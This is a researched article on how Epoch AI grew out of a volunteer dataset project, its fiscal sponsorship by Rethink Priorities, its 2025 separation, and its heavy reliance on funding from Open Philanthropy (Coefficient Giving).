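# The founding of Epoch AI at Rethink Priorities and its later ties to effective altruism

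## How Epoch AI began, 2021–2022

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that tracks the development of artificial intelligence and forecasts where it may lead. It keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, tests new models, and builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for measuring what a model can do. Epoch AI describes its purpose in *Making sense of AI* as helping people understand AI "from a neutral perspective". In a typical piece of work, published in November 2026, it estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

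Epoch developed in the community around effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good. Many of them came to worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and EA donors paid for much of the early research on that danger. The AI safety community, made up of researchers, organisations and funders who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, partly overlaps with EA. Two EA-linked organisations were involved with Epoch from its first months. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is its largest donor. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, was its fiscal sponsor from 2022 to early 2025, meaning roughly that it provided a legal home while Epoch had no charity of its own.

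Whether Epoch has since moved beyond effective altruism (EA), the movement it came from, depends on which of five ties one considers. The legal tie is to whoever employs Epoch's staff and is legally responsible for the organisation, and the financial tie is to whoever funds it. Personal ties run through its founders, staff and board members, including the places they came from and later went to. Epoch also has an intellectual tie if it takes its questions and assumptions from EA thinkers, and a readership tie if EA organisations use its results. An organisation can cut one tie and keep another. It could leave its sponsor but keep its donor, or keep the donor and find a different public. In 2022 nearly all of Epoch's ties were still to the same small circle, though its readership was already wider.

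### Sevilla and the volunteers

Co-founder Jaime Sevilla is now Epoch AI's chief executive, according to its page *Jaime Sevilla*. He comes from Torrejón de Ardoz, an industrial suburb of Madrid. *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, a profile in Time magazine (Henshall, 2024), describes a talk on rationality and AI that Sevilla gave at his old school during his first year at the Complutense University of Madrid. Pablo Villalobos, a student in the audience, later became the project's first recruit.

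Sevilla finished a double degree in mathematics and computer engineering in 2019 and started a doctorate at the University of Aberdeen in 2020, according to his *cv*. His doctoral research, funded by a Marie Skłodowska-Curie grant from the European Commission, was on ways to explain the conclusions of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. It had little to do with forecasting AI. Other work listed on the cv was closer to EA's concerns. Since 2019 he had been a research affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that studies threats to humanity's survival. In 2021 he co-founded the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which promotes better management of global risks in Spanish-speaking countries, and became its interim director. CSER's *Jaime Sevilla* page also mentions earlier work on technological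 forecasting, including methods for combining several people's forecasts into one.

The data on AI began as a side project. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla recalled his surprise, as a doctoral student, that nobody had systematically analysed the trends that matter for AI. He knew of a 2018 OpenAI post on AI and compute, but little else. Tamay Besiroglu, another founder, described a slightly different gap on Epoch AI's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*. Academics studied narrow questions with great care, Besiroglu said, while people who thought about the big picture did so loosely, by analogy with evolution or the human brain. Besiroglu was excited by the prospect of studying the big picture with academic care.

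Sevilla and Villalobos started by counting parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. These were easy to count because papers usually report the total or give enough detail to work it out. In an appeal for help, *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, Sevilla wrote that the pair had over 100 entries and invited volunteers to give an hour a week. Anyone who could work out the number of parameters in a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, was qualified.

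In June 2021 the two of them and Juan Felipe Cerón published the result, *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, which now appears on Epoch AI's site under the organisation's name. It covered 139 systems from 1952 to 2021, and they offered $5 for every mistake found or system added, up to $600 in all. Their main finding was that language models had started to grow much faster between 2016 and 2018, going from doubling in size about every 18 months to doubling every four to eight months. They called the dataset "biased and noisy" and the support it gave "weak". In the acknowledgements they thanked the Spanish effective altruism community for a space in which to incubate such projects, and credited the Marie Curie grant, which was European public money, with supporting Sevilla's work.

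Sevilla also recruited on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. On 1 July 2021 he shared the dataset there in a link post titled *Parameter counts in Machine Learning*, to reach what he called "a relevant audience". Collaborators would have to attend weekly meetings, read assigned papers and record information in a spreadsheet. Sevilla recommended the work as a good first project for people interested in machine learning.

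According to Henshall, the people who answered Sevilla's call became the initial team. Henshall also writes that Sevilla paused his doctorate before making the call, but his CV dates the pause to 2022, months after the forum post. More likely, Sevilla found the volunteers first and decided to leave Aberdeen later, once the project had become too big to run as an evening hobby.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made the group's reputation, shows who had joined. Its citation for the 2021 dataset lists nine people: Sevilla, Villalobos, Cerón, Matthew Burtell, Lennart Heim, Amogh Nanjajjar, Anson Ho, Besiroglu and Marius Hobbhahn. All of them except Cerón, Burtell and Nanjajjar went on to found Epoch, together with a software developer, Eduardo Infante-Roldán.

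When the paper came out in February 2022, it listed Ho at St Andrews, where he studied physics, Hobbhahn at Tübingen, Villalobos at the Complutense and Besiroglu at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Heim was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and had done part of the work during a summer fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative that also produced his series *Transformative AI and Compute*. Besiroglu had earlier worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and led strategy for Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Three of the seven founders, Sevilla, Heim and Besiroglu, had been at institutes devoted to humanity's long-term risks before Epoch existed. Many people in those years were involved in both such institutes and effective altruism, though a post at one does not show that someone was an effective altruist.

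### What the compute paper measured

Parameter counts measure a model's size but are a poorer guide to how much work went into making it. To measure that work, the group turned to training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Earlier research had linked the abilities of AI models to their scale, so Sevilla and colleagues treated compute as a measurable proxy for progress in the field.

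They assembled 123 "milestone" systems. Each system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art, and be notable in some way, such as having more than 1,000 citations or clear historical importance. They relied on their own judgement for papers from 2020 onwards, which had not had time to collect citations.

Many papers do not report training compute, so the researchers estimated it using two methods that OpenAI had set out in 2018. One method counts the operations a model needs to process a single example and scales that up by the amount of training. The other uses the hardware's speed, training time and average utilization. For example, if a company trained a model for ten days (864,000 seconds) on 100 chips, each capable of 10¹⁴ operations a second and running at a third of capacity on average, the total would be about 3 × 10²¹ operations, or FLOP.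 The researchers had applied both methods to a few papers and found that the answers differed by up to a factor of two. To account for this, they multiplied each estimate by a random factor between a half and two and refitted the trend, repeating this 1,000 times to see how far the trend moved. They counted only the final training run, not earlier trial runs.

Estimating training compute has since become harder because the leading companies disclose less. Sevilla told Filan that Epoch later made two estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra. It based one on the chips Google probably had and the likely length of training, and the other on how much compute a model with Gemini Ultra's benchmark scores should have needed. The two roughly agreed on 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though Sevilla still thought the figure might be wrong by a factor of five.

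Sevilla and colleagues identified three trends in the 2022 data, each with its own era. The Pre Deep Learning Era runs up to 2010. In the Deep Learning Era, many-layered neural networks trained on graphics chips came to dominate the field. The Large-Scale Era begins in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, when big companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times the compute of other models of the time. Ordinary models continued on their own trend, so the last two rows of the table overlap in time. The doubling times and their 95% ranges come from Sevilla and colleagues, and the yearly growth in the last column is calculated from the doubling times.

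| Trend | Period | Models in the fit | Doubling time | 95% range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre Deep Learning | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | about 1.5 times |
| Deep Learning, regular scale | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | about 4.3 times |
| Large-scale | September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | about 2.3 times |

A doubling time is the time that has passed divided by the number of doublings that fit into it. For the earliest trend, the fitted line climbs from about 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952 to about 2 × 10¹⁴ in 2010. The end is some 6.7 billion times the start, and since 2 multiplied by itself 32.6 times gives 6.7 billion, compute doubled 32.6 times over those 58 years:

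doubling time = 696 months ÷ log₂(6.7 × 10⁹) = 696 ÷ 32.6 ≈ 21.3 months

The paper gives this number as roughly 20 months in the abstract and 18 in the conclusion. Rounding the slope of the line to a single digit gives 18. The difference matters little because the 95% range is so wide.

Until around 2010, training compute grew about as fast as computers improved, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Afterwards it grew far faster than chips improved, so developers must have been buying more of them. Sevilla told Filan in 2024 that each year the chips used for training gave about 35% more computation for the same money, while training compute grew fourfold. Longer training runs and less precise arithmetic accounted for some of the difference, and bigger budgets accounted for most of the rest.

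OpenAI's 2018 analysis had found a much shorter doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Alex Lyzhov had added newer models to OpenAI's data and concluded that growth then stalled, with compute taking more than two years to double. Sevilla and colleagues explained both results. OpenAI had fitted a single trend line to 15 systems, and a jump in compute of two or three orders of magnitude partway through the period made that line much steeper. Lyzhov's comparison began with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that used so much compute for its time that GPT-3, three years later, used only 1.5 times as much.

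The explanation works only if large-scale models really are a separate group, and the paper's evidence for that is weaker. The authors picked the large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their picks. They wrote that they were "not confident" in the distinction and suspected that the slower growth of the large models might be noise, since there were so few of them.

These figures date from early 2022. By 2024, Epoch estimated that the training compute of both notable and frontier models was growing four to five times a year, doubling every five to six months. That is close to the earlier trend for ordinary models and much faster than the earlier trend for large ones. Frontier models are by definition the large ones, so the ten-month doubling time does not fit the later estimate, and the doubts raised about it in 2022 look right.

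### From a side project to an organisation

Our World in Data, The Economist and the OECD, none of which is part of effective altruism, all featured the paper. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) still called it the organisation's most cited work. In *Bahamian Adventures*, a personal account of the period, Sevilla counted the paper among the successes and mentioned that it had also reached WCCI 2022, a computer science conference.

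In June 2021 Sevilla was living on a European doctoral grant. In *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, he says that after the group's first publications he accepted an offer to help Open Philanthropy develop its own models of artificial intelligence. The acknowledgements of the February 2022 paper name Open Philanthropy as his funder. An EA-linked funder was therefore paying Epoch's future director before Epoch existed.

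In April 2022 members of the founding team met for a first retreat. Henshall reports that they decided there to form an organisation and chose the name Epoch with the help of a Twitter poll. Sevilla looked for money from philanthropic donors, and Epoch AI's *Our funding* dates Open Philanthropy's first grant, of $1.96 million, to June. The founders announced Epoch that month, including on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader asked whether publicity for AI scaling might do harm.

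The announcement, still on Epoch AI's site, describes a narrower organisation than today's. Its mission was to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Half of the work would be gathering data on machine learning and extrapolating the trends. The other half would be using those trends in quantitative forecasting models built with methods from economics and statistics. The founders also wanted to help create a field of AI forecasting, and gave the release of their dataset as an example.

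They said they hoped to inform grantmakers, policy-makers and technical researchers, whose decisions about AI strategy depended on when and how fast AI would advance. Listing grantmakers first suggests they had EA funders in mind, because in 2022 few funders outside effective altruism had a strategy that depended on when transformative AI would arrive.

Other parts of the announcement support the same conclusion. Ho had just published explanations of two well-known forecasting models from Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates how much compute a transformative system would need, by comparison with the human brain and with evolution, and when someone will be able to afford that much. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model estimates the chance of success from how long researchers have been trying and from the record of other ambitious technologies. Epoch's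 data on doubling times could be used directly in Cotra's kind of model, where it could change a funder's estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. If transformative AI needs 1,000 times the compute of today's largest model, that is about ten doublings, which take five years at six months each and more than eight at ten months each.

Davidson was also one of Epoch's two advisers. The other was Neil Thompson of MIT, who had argued in 2020 that deep learning's compute needs were growing faster than hardware was improving. The announcement listed two to four full-time jobs for that summer, with salaries from $60,000 for entry-level roles to $80,000 for senior ones.

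The text originally listed MIT's computer science laboratory among Epoch's close collaborators. Epoch later removed the name and added a correction saying that it collaborated with individual MIT researchers but was not permitted to use the university's name to imply a close collaboration or partnership. The remaining close collaborators listed were Open Philanthropy and the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, which was also Epoch's new fiscal sponsor. Thompson, who was at MIT, remained an adviser.

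Some of the founders kept other affiliations after joining Epoch. In July 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues returned to the subject of the first dataset in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*. They found that language models had grown by five orders of magnitude in four years, while the previous seven orders of magnitude had taken almost seven decades. Six of the seven founders signed the paper as members of Epoch. Of these, Villalobos and Ho listed no other affiliation, while Sevilla still listed Aberdeen, Besiroglu MIT, Heim the Centre for the Governance of AI and Hobbhahn Tübingen.

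## What Rethink Priorities provided: fiscal sponsorship and incubation

When Open Philanthropy made its first grant in June 2022, Epoch had seven founders but was not a legal entity, so it could not employ anyone, sign a contract or receive a tax-deductible gift. To set up their own charity in the United States, founders have to incorporate it, find directors and apply for tax-exempt status, which can take many months. Fiscal sponsorship lets them start work sooner, because an existing charity takes in the project, receives its money and employs its staff. Rethink Priorities, an EA-linked charity, did this for Epoch until early 2025, so Epoch was legally part of it for more than two years.

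### One gift, step by step

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave Epoch $600,000 for general support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Tallinn and a few other donors on grants, lists the gift in its 2024 records, with Epoch AI as the organisation and Rethink Priorities as the receiving charity.

Tallinn's gift needed a charity to receive it because, according to Epoch AI, it came from a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor pays into the account, takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends where the money should go. Such funds normally pay registered charities, and Rethink Priorities was the charity running Epoch's work at the time.

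Money of this kind becomes the sponsor's property when it arrives. Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report*, which covers 2024, uses the term "variance power" for a sponsor's legal ownership of the money together with "the ultimate authority over the use of the funds". If donors or project leaders grant it that power, Rethink Priorities treats the project as one of its own programmes and includes the project's income and spending in its own accounts. Rethink Priorities listed Epoch in the report among the projects for which it held restricted money, so it owned the money but had to spend it on Epoch's work.

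Rethink Priorities also charges a fee, which usually starts at 14% for new projects, depending on their size and complexity, according to its page *Special Projects*. At that rate, $84,000 of Tallinn's gift would have gone to administration, leaving Epoch $516,000 to spend. Epoch signed up in 2022 and may have paid a different rate.

The sponsor also has to employ the project's staff, because a project that is not a legal entity cannot employ anyone. Rethink Priorities' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), its tax return for 2024, lists Sevilla as "CEO Epoch" with pay of $133,489 and Besiroglu as "Associate Director (Epoch)" with $207,277, including a signing bonus of $62,860. Rethink Priorities also paid Ege Erdil, an Epoch researcher with an address in Ankara, as a contractor. It hired staff outside the United States through either its British subsidiary or an outsourcing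 firm that employs people in many countries. This must have been useful to Epoch, whose founders came from universities in several countries.

The sponsor also signs the contracts, pays the invoices, files the tax returns and carries the resulting liability. If Epoch had had a dispute with an employee or broken an agreement with a supplier, the claim would have been against Rethink Priorities. This is one reason a sponsor has the final say over spending. It must be able to refuse a payment that would break the law or fall outside its charitable purpose.

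In a call for new projects for 2024, Rethink Priorities wrote that founders "maintain autonomy and decision-making authority" while it gives them operational support, financial oversight and the use of its tax-exempt status. That promise can be reconciled with the sponsor's ultimate authority over the money if the founders decide what to study and publish, and the sponsor checks that each payment is lawful and within the donor's terms. Even so, the founders' freedom depends on an agreement with the sponsor, whereas the director of an independent charity answers to that charity's own board.

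The date of Tallinn's gift is uncertain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists it under 2024 and Epoch under January 2025. At the end of 2024, donors owed Rethink Priorities only $249,470 for all its work, less than half of Tallinn's $600,000, so either the money had already arrived or Rethink Priorities had not yet counted it. The second explanation fits Epoch's date better, since the gift could have been recommended in 2024 and paid in January. If so, it reached Rethink Priorities shortly before Epoch left, and Rethink Priorities would have had to pass on any unspent money.

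### The Special Projects programme

Rethink Priorities supported Epoch through its Special Projects team, which grew out of its operations department. Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, a profile of the charity, dates the launch of the Special Projects programme to July 2022. Epoch's founders had announced in June that Rethink Priorities was their sponsor, so Epoch was a client before the programme formally existed.

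Rethink Priorities (2022) then made its public announcement on 21 September. The charity had grown from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to nearly 50 in four years, and believed it had become good at running an organisation. It now offered that skill to "promising EA initiatives", especially longtermist ones, which aim to improve the far future. Unlike an ordinary payroll company, which will work for almost any client that pays, Rethink Priorities meant to support projects it wanted to see happen, so its sponsorship was also a sign of approval.

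The first team had an acting director, Carolyn Footitt, and two associates, one of whom, María de la Lama, later moved to Epoch. According to Rethink Priorities' *Seeking Expressions of Interest for Special Projects Next Year*, the team grew to the equivalent of five full-time staff in 2023. Its services go well beyond what the law requires of a sponsor. Besides handling accounting, payroll and tax, the team applies for visas, books venues, writes newsletters, trains managers and reviews project leaders' grant applications. It also runs hiring rounds, from job materials to interviews.

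Epoch most needed help with hiring. In September 2022, Rethink Priorities' Special Projects team was helping it fill several research posts. In its impact report for that year, Epoch counted 13 staff, equal to nine full-time, and called the team "a core part of our success". Sevilla wrote in a testimonial for Rethink Priorities, "We could not have managed our recent hiring rounds without it", and said the team had also freed hundreds of hours that Epoch would otherwise have spent on operations. The testimonial appears on the page where Rethink Priorities invites new clients, so it is not an independent review, but Epoch gave the team similar credit in its own report.

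Epoch would have looked like an EA project to someone who knew only its fiscal sponsor and the sponsor's other clients. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, joined in 2023. That year Rethink Priorities also sponsored the Existential Risk Alliance, which runs research fellowships, and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Consultants for Impact had previously been called the Effective Altruism Consulting Network, Condor Camp introduced Brazilian students to EA and longtermism, and The Insect Institute came from the animal welfare side of the movement.

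Rethink Priorities has published slightly inconsistent figures for the programme's size. Impala's profile gives sponsored projects' direct costs as $5.1 million "in 2023 alone", while an earlier version of Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* page gives the same sum for the whole period from 2022 to the end of 2023. The difference is probably small, since the programme ran for only half of 2022 and had few projects then. By the end of 2023 the team had brought 71 people into sponsored projects, 42 of whom it recruited itself.

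Rethink Priorities reported direct costs of $6.4 million for 2024 across ten projects, which together had 39 staff at year-end. By the end of 2025, the running total was $19.7 million and 15 projects, from 195 expressions of interest.

According to its *Transparency* page, Rethink Priorities includes every project it sponsors in its published revenue and expenses. These totals therefore make its own research programme look bigger than it is. In 2024, Special Projects accounted for $9.7 million of the $15.9 million the charity spent on its programmes. About a third of that $9.7 million was a single grant to Epoch's new corporation, made as Epoch prepared to leave.

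### Whether Rethink Priorities incubated Epoch

Incubation means helping to create or shape an organisation, which is more than giving an existing team a legal home. Rethink Priorities has used the word loosely. In its tax return for 2024, it says its Special Projects team supports projects that the charity "fiscally sponsors, incubates, or directly launches". It then lists Epoch among projects that were "fiscally sponsored or incubated", without separating the two groups.

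The 2022 announcement distinguishes more clearly between incubation and sponsorship. In an incubated project, Rethink Priorities' own staff develop something new that later closes or becomes independent. A sponsored project has outside founders, who pay a fee and keep control. The announcement listed Condor Camp as incubated, and Renan Araújo, a researcher at the charity, was keeping its alumni involved and planning what to do next in Brazil. Epoch was not listed as incubated, but Rethink Priorities wrote that the team had "helped to launch" it and was continuing to sponsor it. In a later review, *5 years of RP*, the charity took credit for "launching" Condor Camp but only for "fiscally sponsoring" Epoch and Apollo Research.

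Sevilla's group had its idea, most of its founders and its best-known paper before its arrangement with Rethink Priorities began, and the first grant came from Open Philanthropy. Rethink Priorities was not an incubator in the full sense, because it did not supply Epoch's idea, founders or first money.

An incubator might also shape a new organisation's plans, but the research plan in Epoch's founding announcement largely continued what Sevilla's group had been doing for a year. The announcement did name Rethink Priorities' AI governance team as a close collaborator, and the two groups surely talked about research.

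Epoch did receive the practical side of incubation. Rethink Priorities gave it a legal home within months of the founders' first retreat, ran its first hiring rounds and took over administration that would otherwise have fallen to researchers. One could argue that this counts as incubation. Without a charity to receive the money, Open Philanthropy's grant and the first jobs would have had to wait or take another form. The help with hiring also mattered because early hires do a lot to shape an organisation.

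Another sponsor could have done the same, which weakens this argument. Rethink Charity, a separate organisation, decided to close its own sponsorship programme in 2022 because it thought that others now offered equally good or better service at a similar price. It named Rethink Priorities and EV Operations, both aligned with EA, as examples. When Sevilla wrote that Epoch could not have managed its hiring without the team, he was comparing the team's help with no such help at all. Rethink Priorities made Epoch's start faster and easier, but Epoch would probably have existed without it, with much the same people and research. It is accurate to say that Rethink Priorities sponsored Epoch, but "incubated" is fair only if it means help with setting up.

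### The separation

Epoch is now Epoch Artificial Intelligence, Inc., a nonprofit corporation formed in Delaware. American organisations often incorporate there and register in the state where they work. Epoch's *Statement of Information* (2024) to the California Secretary of State, which de la Lama signed on 2 December 2024, lists a main office in San Francisco and another in Berkeley. It names Besiroglu as chief executive and Sevilla as treasurer. These titles were probably a formality, since Rethink Priorities' return for the same year lists Sevilla as Epoch's CEO.

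For most of 2024 the corporation had few operations. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc* reproduces its first tax return, which covers January to December 2024 and shows no assets at the start of the year. The corporation took in $180,010, of which $100,000 was fees for services and $80,010 was donations. It spent $84,231, including about $51,000 on contractors and professional fees, with the rest going to items such as software, meals and travel. Its officers worked between one and four hours a week and received no salaries.

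The two tax returns and the audited accounts show where Epoch's people and money were:

| In 2024 | At Rethink Priorities | At Epoch's own corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Sevilla | 40 hours a week, $133,489 | 4 hours a week, unpaid |
| Besiroglu | 40 hours a week, $207,277 | 3 hours a week, unpaid |
| Money at the end of the year | $1,364,883 restricted to Epoch, and about $3 million more owed to the corporation | $95,779 |

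Epoch reported raising about $7 million and spending about $3 million in 2024. The corporation's own return covers less than 3% of either sum, so nearly all of Epoch's activity must still have run through the sponsor. Rethink Priorities does not report Epoch's spending separately, but its total of $6.4 million for ten projects is consistent with one of them having spent $3 million.

The money left over also roughly matches what Epoch raised and spent. Raising $7 million and spending $3 million would leave $4 million, plus any savings from earlier years. At the end of the year, Rethink Priorities held $1.36 million for Epoch and had committed another $3.08 million to the corporation as a grant. With the corporation's own cash, that makes $4.5 million. The match is only rough because Rethink Priorities counts a gift when the donor makes a firm promise, and Epoch may count it at another time.

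Rethink Priorities made the $3.08 million grant to transfer the project's money to Epoch's new corporation. A sponsor owns the money it holds for a project, so when the project leaves, the sponsor grants that money to the new charity. Rethink Priorities recorded the grant as a 2024 expense but paid almost none of it that year. The new corporation counted only cash it had received, and its donations from all sources came to $80,010, so at least $3.0 million of the grant was still unpaid at the end of the year.

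Donors had originally given this money for Epoch's work, so including the grant in Epoch's total funding would count the same money twice. The grant also let Rethink Priorities keep a small part of its earlier oversight, because its grantees must report on their progress and finances when asked.

Epoch began to operate independently in early 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $646,000 for Epoch in its 2026 round, this time with Epoch Artificial Intelligence, Inc. as the receiving charity.

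No reason for the move appears in these filings, but cost is a likely one. At 14%, sponsorship of an organisation spending $3 million a year would cost around $420,000, enough to pay several administrators. Epoch had also hired de la Lama, who knew the sponsor's side of the work. The corporation's $100,000 in fees shows that Epoch had begun to sell services, and it may have preferred to sign its own contracts with clients.

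Other clients left Rethink Priorities in the same way, so the move does not show a break with effective altruism. The Existential Risk Alliance became an independent nonprofit, and Rethink Priorities now lists Apollo Research as a former client. Even the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which had been Rethink Priorities' own AI policy team, had a separate corporation by 2026. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, the institute, Apollo Research and Epoch each received money in its own name from the same two donors, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz.

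## Who has donated to Epoch

Epoch changed its legal home in early 2025 but kept its main donor. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made the first grant in June 2022 and by far the largest in October 2026. Eight other donors have each given $70,000 or more. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists 19 donations above that threshold:

| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,960,000 | General support |
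| February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" on AI |
| March 2023 | Carl Shulman | $100,000 | General support |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 (date disputed) | Open Philanthropy | $4,132,488 | General support |
| September 2024 | Sentinel Bio | $80,000 | Tracking biological AI models |
| January 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | General support |
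| January 2025 | Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | General support |
| January 2025 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, via Manifund | $200,000 | Pilot for a new benchmark |
| March 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $8,500,000 | General support |
| September 2025 | Sentinel Bio | $85,000 | Tracking biological AI models |
| December 2025 | Girish Sastry | $100,000 | Robotics research |
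| December 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | Not given | Pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems |
| March 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $2,740,000 | Public data centre tracker |
| May 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $195,000 | General support |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $600,000 | Compute budget |
| October 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $22,732,096 | General support |
| October 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $451,000 | General support |

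General support is money that Epoch may spend on any of its work. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. FrontierMath: Open Problems is a later benchmark of problems that mathematicians had not solved.

### How much comes from one source

The listed amounts add up to $50.1 million. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of that, about 96%, and all other donors together gave $2.2 million. These totals and the shares by period below are calculated from the amounts Epoch has published.

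| Period | Coefficient Giving | All other donors | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 to December 2024 | $13.2 million | $0.2 million | 99% |
| 2025 | $8.6 million | $1.4 million | 86% |
| January to October 2026 | $26.1 million | $0.6 million | 98% |

Epoch seemed to be growing less dependent on its main donor, Coefficient Giving, in 2025, when its other donors gave more than seven times as much as in all earlier years combined. In 2026 the other donors gave less than half as much as in 2025, while Coefficient Giving's grants tripled.

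Most of that jump comes from a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Without it, Coefficient Giving's share for the year would be 84%, close to the 2025 figure. The grant probably covers several years, though Epoch does not publish its term. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) reported spending $5 million that year, less than a quarter of the grant.

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also supplied much of the money Epoch received in 2026 from donors other than Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund records that $542,000 of its 2026 gift to Epoch was his and $104,000 was Tallinn's. Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz* names him and his wife, Cari Tuna, as the organization's main funders. If all of Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants to Epoch were the couple's money, then Tallinn's $104,000 was the only listed donation that year from anyone else. The amount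 from others could be higher, because the couple may not be Open Philanthropy's only funders.

The list leaves out gifts under $70,000 and gives no amount for Schmidt Sciences, but neither gap could change Coefficient Giving's overall share much. Epoch AI received five gifts totaling $5,975 on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. Lowering Coefficient Giving's share to 90% would take about 45 unlisted gifts of just under $70,000. The Schmidt Sciences gift must have been at least $70,000, or Epoch would not have listed it. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* put the typical size of its projects at $100,000 to $1 million. A gift at the top of that range would lower Coefficient Giving's share to 78% for 2025 and to 94% overall.

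The date of the $4.13 million grant affects the yearly shares more. Epoch dates it to April 2024, but Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives February 2025 and a two-year term. Good Ventures is the couple's foundation, which Tuna founded in 2011 and chairs, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025).

Epoch's yearly totals fit its own date for the grant better than the funder's. Epoch reported raising $10.3 million from donors and clients in 2025. The gifts it lists for that year already come to almost $10 million, and the grant would bring them to $14.1 million. For 2024, when Epoch reported raising $7 million, the only other gift listed is $80,000 from Sentinel Bio. Epoch therefore almost certainly counted the grant as 2024 income. Perhaps Open Philanthropy agreed to it that year and completed the formalities in February 2025,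 around the time Epoch became independent, though neither organisation has explained the difference. Using the funder's date would raise Coefficient Giving's share for 2025 from 86% to 90% but leave the total unchanged.

### Why donors gave

Open Philanthropy explained its grants very briefly. Its *Epoch — General Support (2022)* describes Epoch as investigating trends in machine learning and forecasting the development of transformative AI. For the $6.9 million grant in 2023, Open Philanthropy wrote that Epoch's research helps people understand the pace of progress and forecast both advanced AI and "its subsequent economic impacts". Good Ventures used nearly the same words for the $4.13 million grant.

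The smaller grant of February 2023 was for "worldview investigations", Open Philanthropy's name for research into the large, uncertain questions on which its strategy depended, such as when transformative AI would arrive. The same programme produced the forecasting models by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson that Epoch had studied in 2022.

Open Philanthropy made all these grants under its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists even the $70,000 for improving a mathematics benchmark. Open Philanthropy was therefore funding Epoch's research as part of an effort to reduce those risks. That does not mean Epoch had to share this aim, and the published reasons for the grants concern only the usefulness of better forecasts.

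Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, explained the $200,000 for a benchmark pilot more fully in Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*. He argued that a credible way to forecast when AI could automate AI research would inform policymakers and could prompt them to act. The money was for computing, data labelling, a software engineer and part of the researchers' salaries, and he planned to help mentor the project. His reservations were that the pilot might fail and that Epoch already had other funding, though none for this project. Austin Chen of Manifund approved the grant but remarked that the public description was sparser than he would have liked, because Epoch did not want anyone to copy the idea first.

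Another Manifund donor, who gave what the donor called a token amount, worried that Epoch's work might do harm. In Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, the donor wrote that the work might persuade more people that AI was important enough to race for, or show competitors that they were falling behind. The donor thought the first effect was small, since most of the relevant people already believed AI was that important. But the donor thought good data could also calm a race by showing the leader that it was ahead, and cited the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union had more missiles.

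### Which donors are outside effective altruism

Donors are best classed as part of effective altruism if they, or whoever chose the gift, have worked for EA organisations or regularly funded them, and as outside it otherwise. This is more useful than asking whether they worry about AI risk, since the AI safety community only partly overlaps with effective altruism, or whether they call themselves effective altruists, since some people who have spent years in EA organisations avoid the label. Coefficient Giving is part of the movement because it is a leading funder of EA organisations.

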